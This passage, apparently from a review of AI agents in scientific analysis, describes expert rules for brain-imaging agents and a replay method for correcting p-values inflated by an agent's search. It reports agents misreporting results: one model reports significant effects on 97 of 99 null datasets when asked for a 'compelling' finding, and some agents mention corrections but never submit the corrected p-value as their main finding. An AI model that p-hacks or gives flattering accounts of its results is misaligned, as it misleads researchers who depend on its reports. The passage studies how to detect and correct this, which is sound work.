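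Expert rules can narrow an agent's options. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Poldrack, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, which gives agents that analyze brain scans rules about which analyses they may use, which checks they must run and how much they may claim. It also runs alternative analyses to see whether a conclusion depends on the method. Across seven models, the share of tasks on which the agent's first choice of tool was correct rose from 23.3% to 93.6%. The share of output with support that someone could check rose only from 4.6% to 22.0%. Choosing an analysis tool also differs from choosing a metric, and the rules are specific to brain imaging.

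### Replaying the agent's search

If an agent has already searched through the data and reported a significant result, running the agent again can show how much the search affected it. People can't forget a dataset and analyze it afresh hundreds of times, but an agent can start each run with no memory of the others. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the reported p-value:

1. Run the agent on the full data and keep the code for the analysis it reports.
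2. Draw many random subsamples and run that code on each. Sort them into those where the p-value is at or below the original one and those where it is higher.
3. Give the agent subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and let it choose an analysis from scratch.
4. Count how often it chooses the original analysis in each group.

If $u$ is the reported p-value, $a_1$ is the share of favorable subsamples on which the agent repeats its original choice, and $a_0$ is that share for the others, then

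$$\text{corrected } p = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

When $a_1 = a_0$, the choice doesn't depend on the result and the p-value stays the same. In the minimum-wage example, the agent reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with $p = 0.025$. It repeated that analysis on 12.6% of the favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected value is 0.043. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a confidence bound that allows for the limited number of replays reaches 0.052, so the finding isn't significant under the researchers' test.

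One check of the correction used simulated data from a job program that had no effect on any outcome. When asked for one "compelling, defensible finding", GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect on 97 of 99 datasets. After correction, only five findings remained, or 5.1%, about the rate expected from a valid test. On data from three published studies, altered so that the treatment had no effect, the correction reduced false findings from 97.1% to 5.9%.

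The correction also discards some real findings. When the simulated program had an effect, a preregistered test of the right outcome detected it 78.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the corrected test. For a larger effect, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. Reserving half the data would give roughly 50% and 86%, again assuming that the agent picks the right outcome. Replay therefore isn't much more powerful than a simple split, but it lets the agent use all the data for its original analysis.

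Replays are also expensive. The 5.1% result took 640 replays for each dataset, and the minimum-wage example took 3,000. Each analysis cost $1.68 in Miao and colleagues' study, which used a different agent. At that price, the replays would cost about $1,100 for each dataset and $5,000 for the minimum-wage example. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate.

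Asking the agent to correct its own p-value is unreliable, though it would take much less computation. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses it had run and corrected for them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended heavily on the run. A valid correction of this kind would also have to include analyses the agent would have tried if the data had looked different. In the job program simulations, the agents often mentioned a correction in the report but never submitted the corrected p-value as their main finding.

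Replay doesn't require anyone to know in advance what will bias an agent, which is useful because the sources of bias can differ between models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment and got similar results with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect of a stated belief disappeared. Yet GPT-6-Luna reported 97 false findings when asked for a compelling result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting by significance on the minimum-wage data, but it reported significant effects in 74% of the simulations where none existed.

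The method assumes that the agent describes its analyses truthfully and behaves similarly on small and large samples. The prompt must also stay fixed, because if a person rewrites the request after a disappointing result, replaying only the last request won't account for the rewrite.

Even when all these assumptions hold, replay can detect only choices that depend on the results. An agent that compares the two monitors by accuracy out of habit would do so on every subsample, so the correction would not change the p-value for A's higher accuracy, however many replays were run. That p-value is about 0.0002 if B catches every violation that A does.
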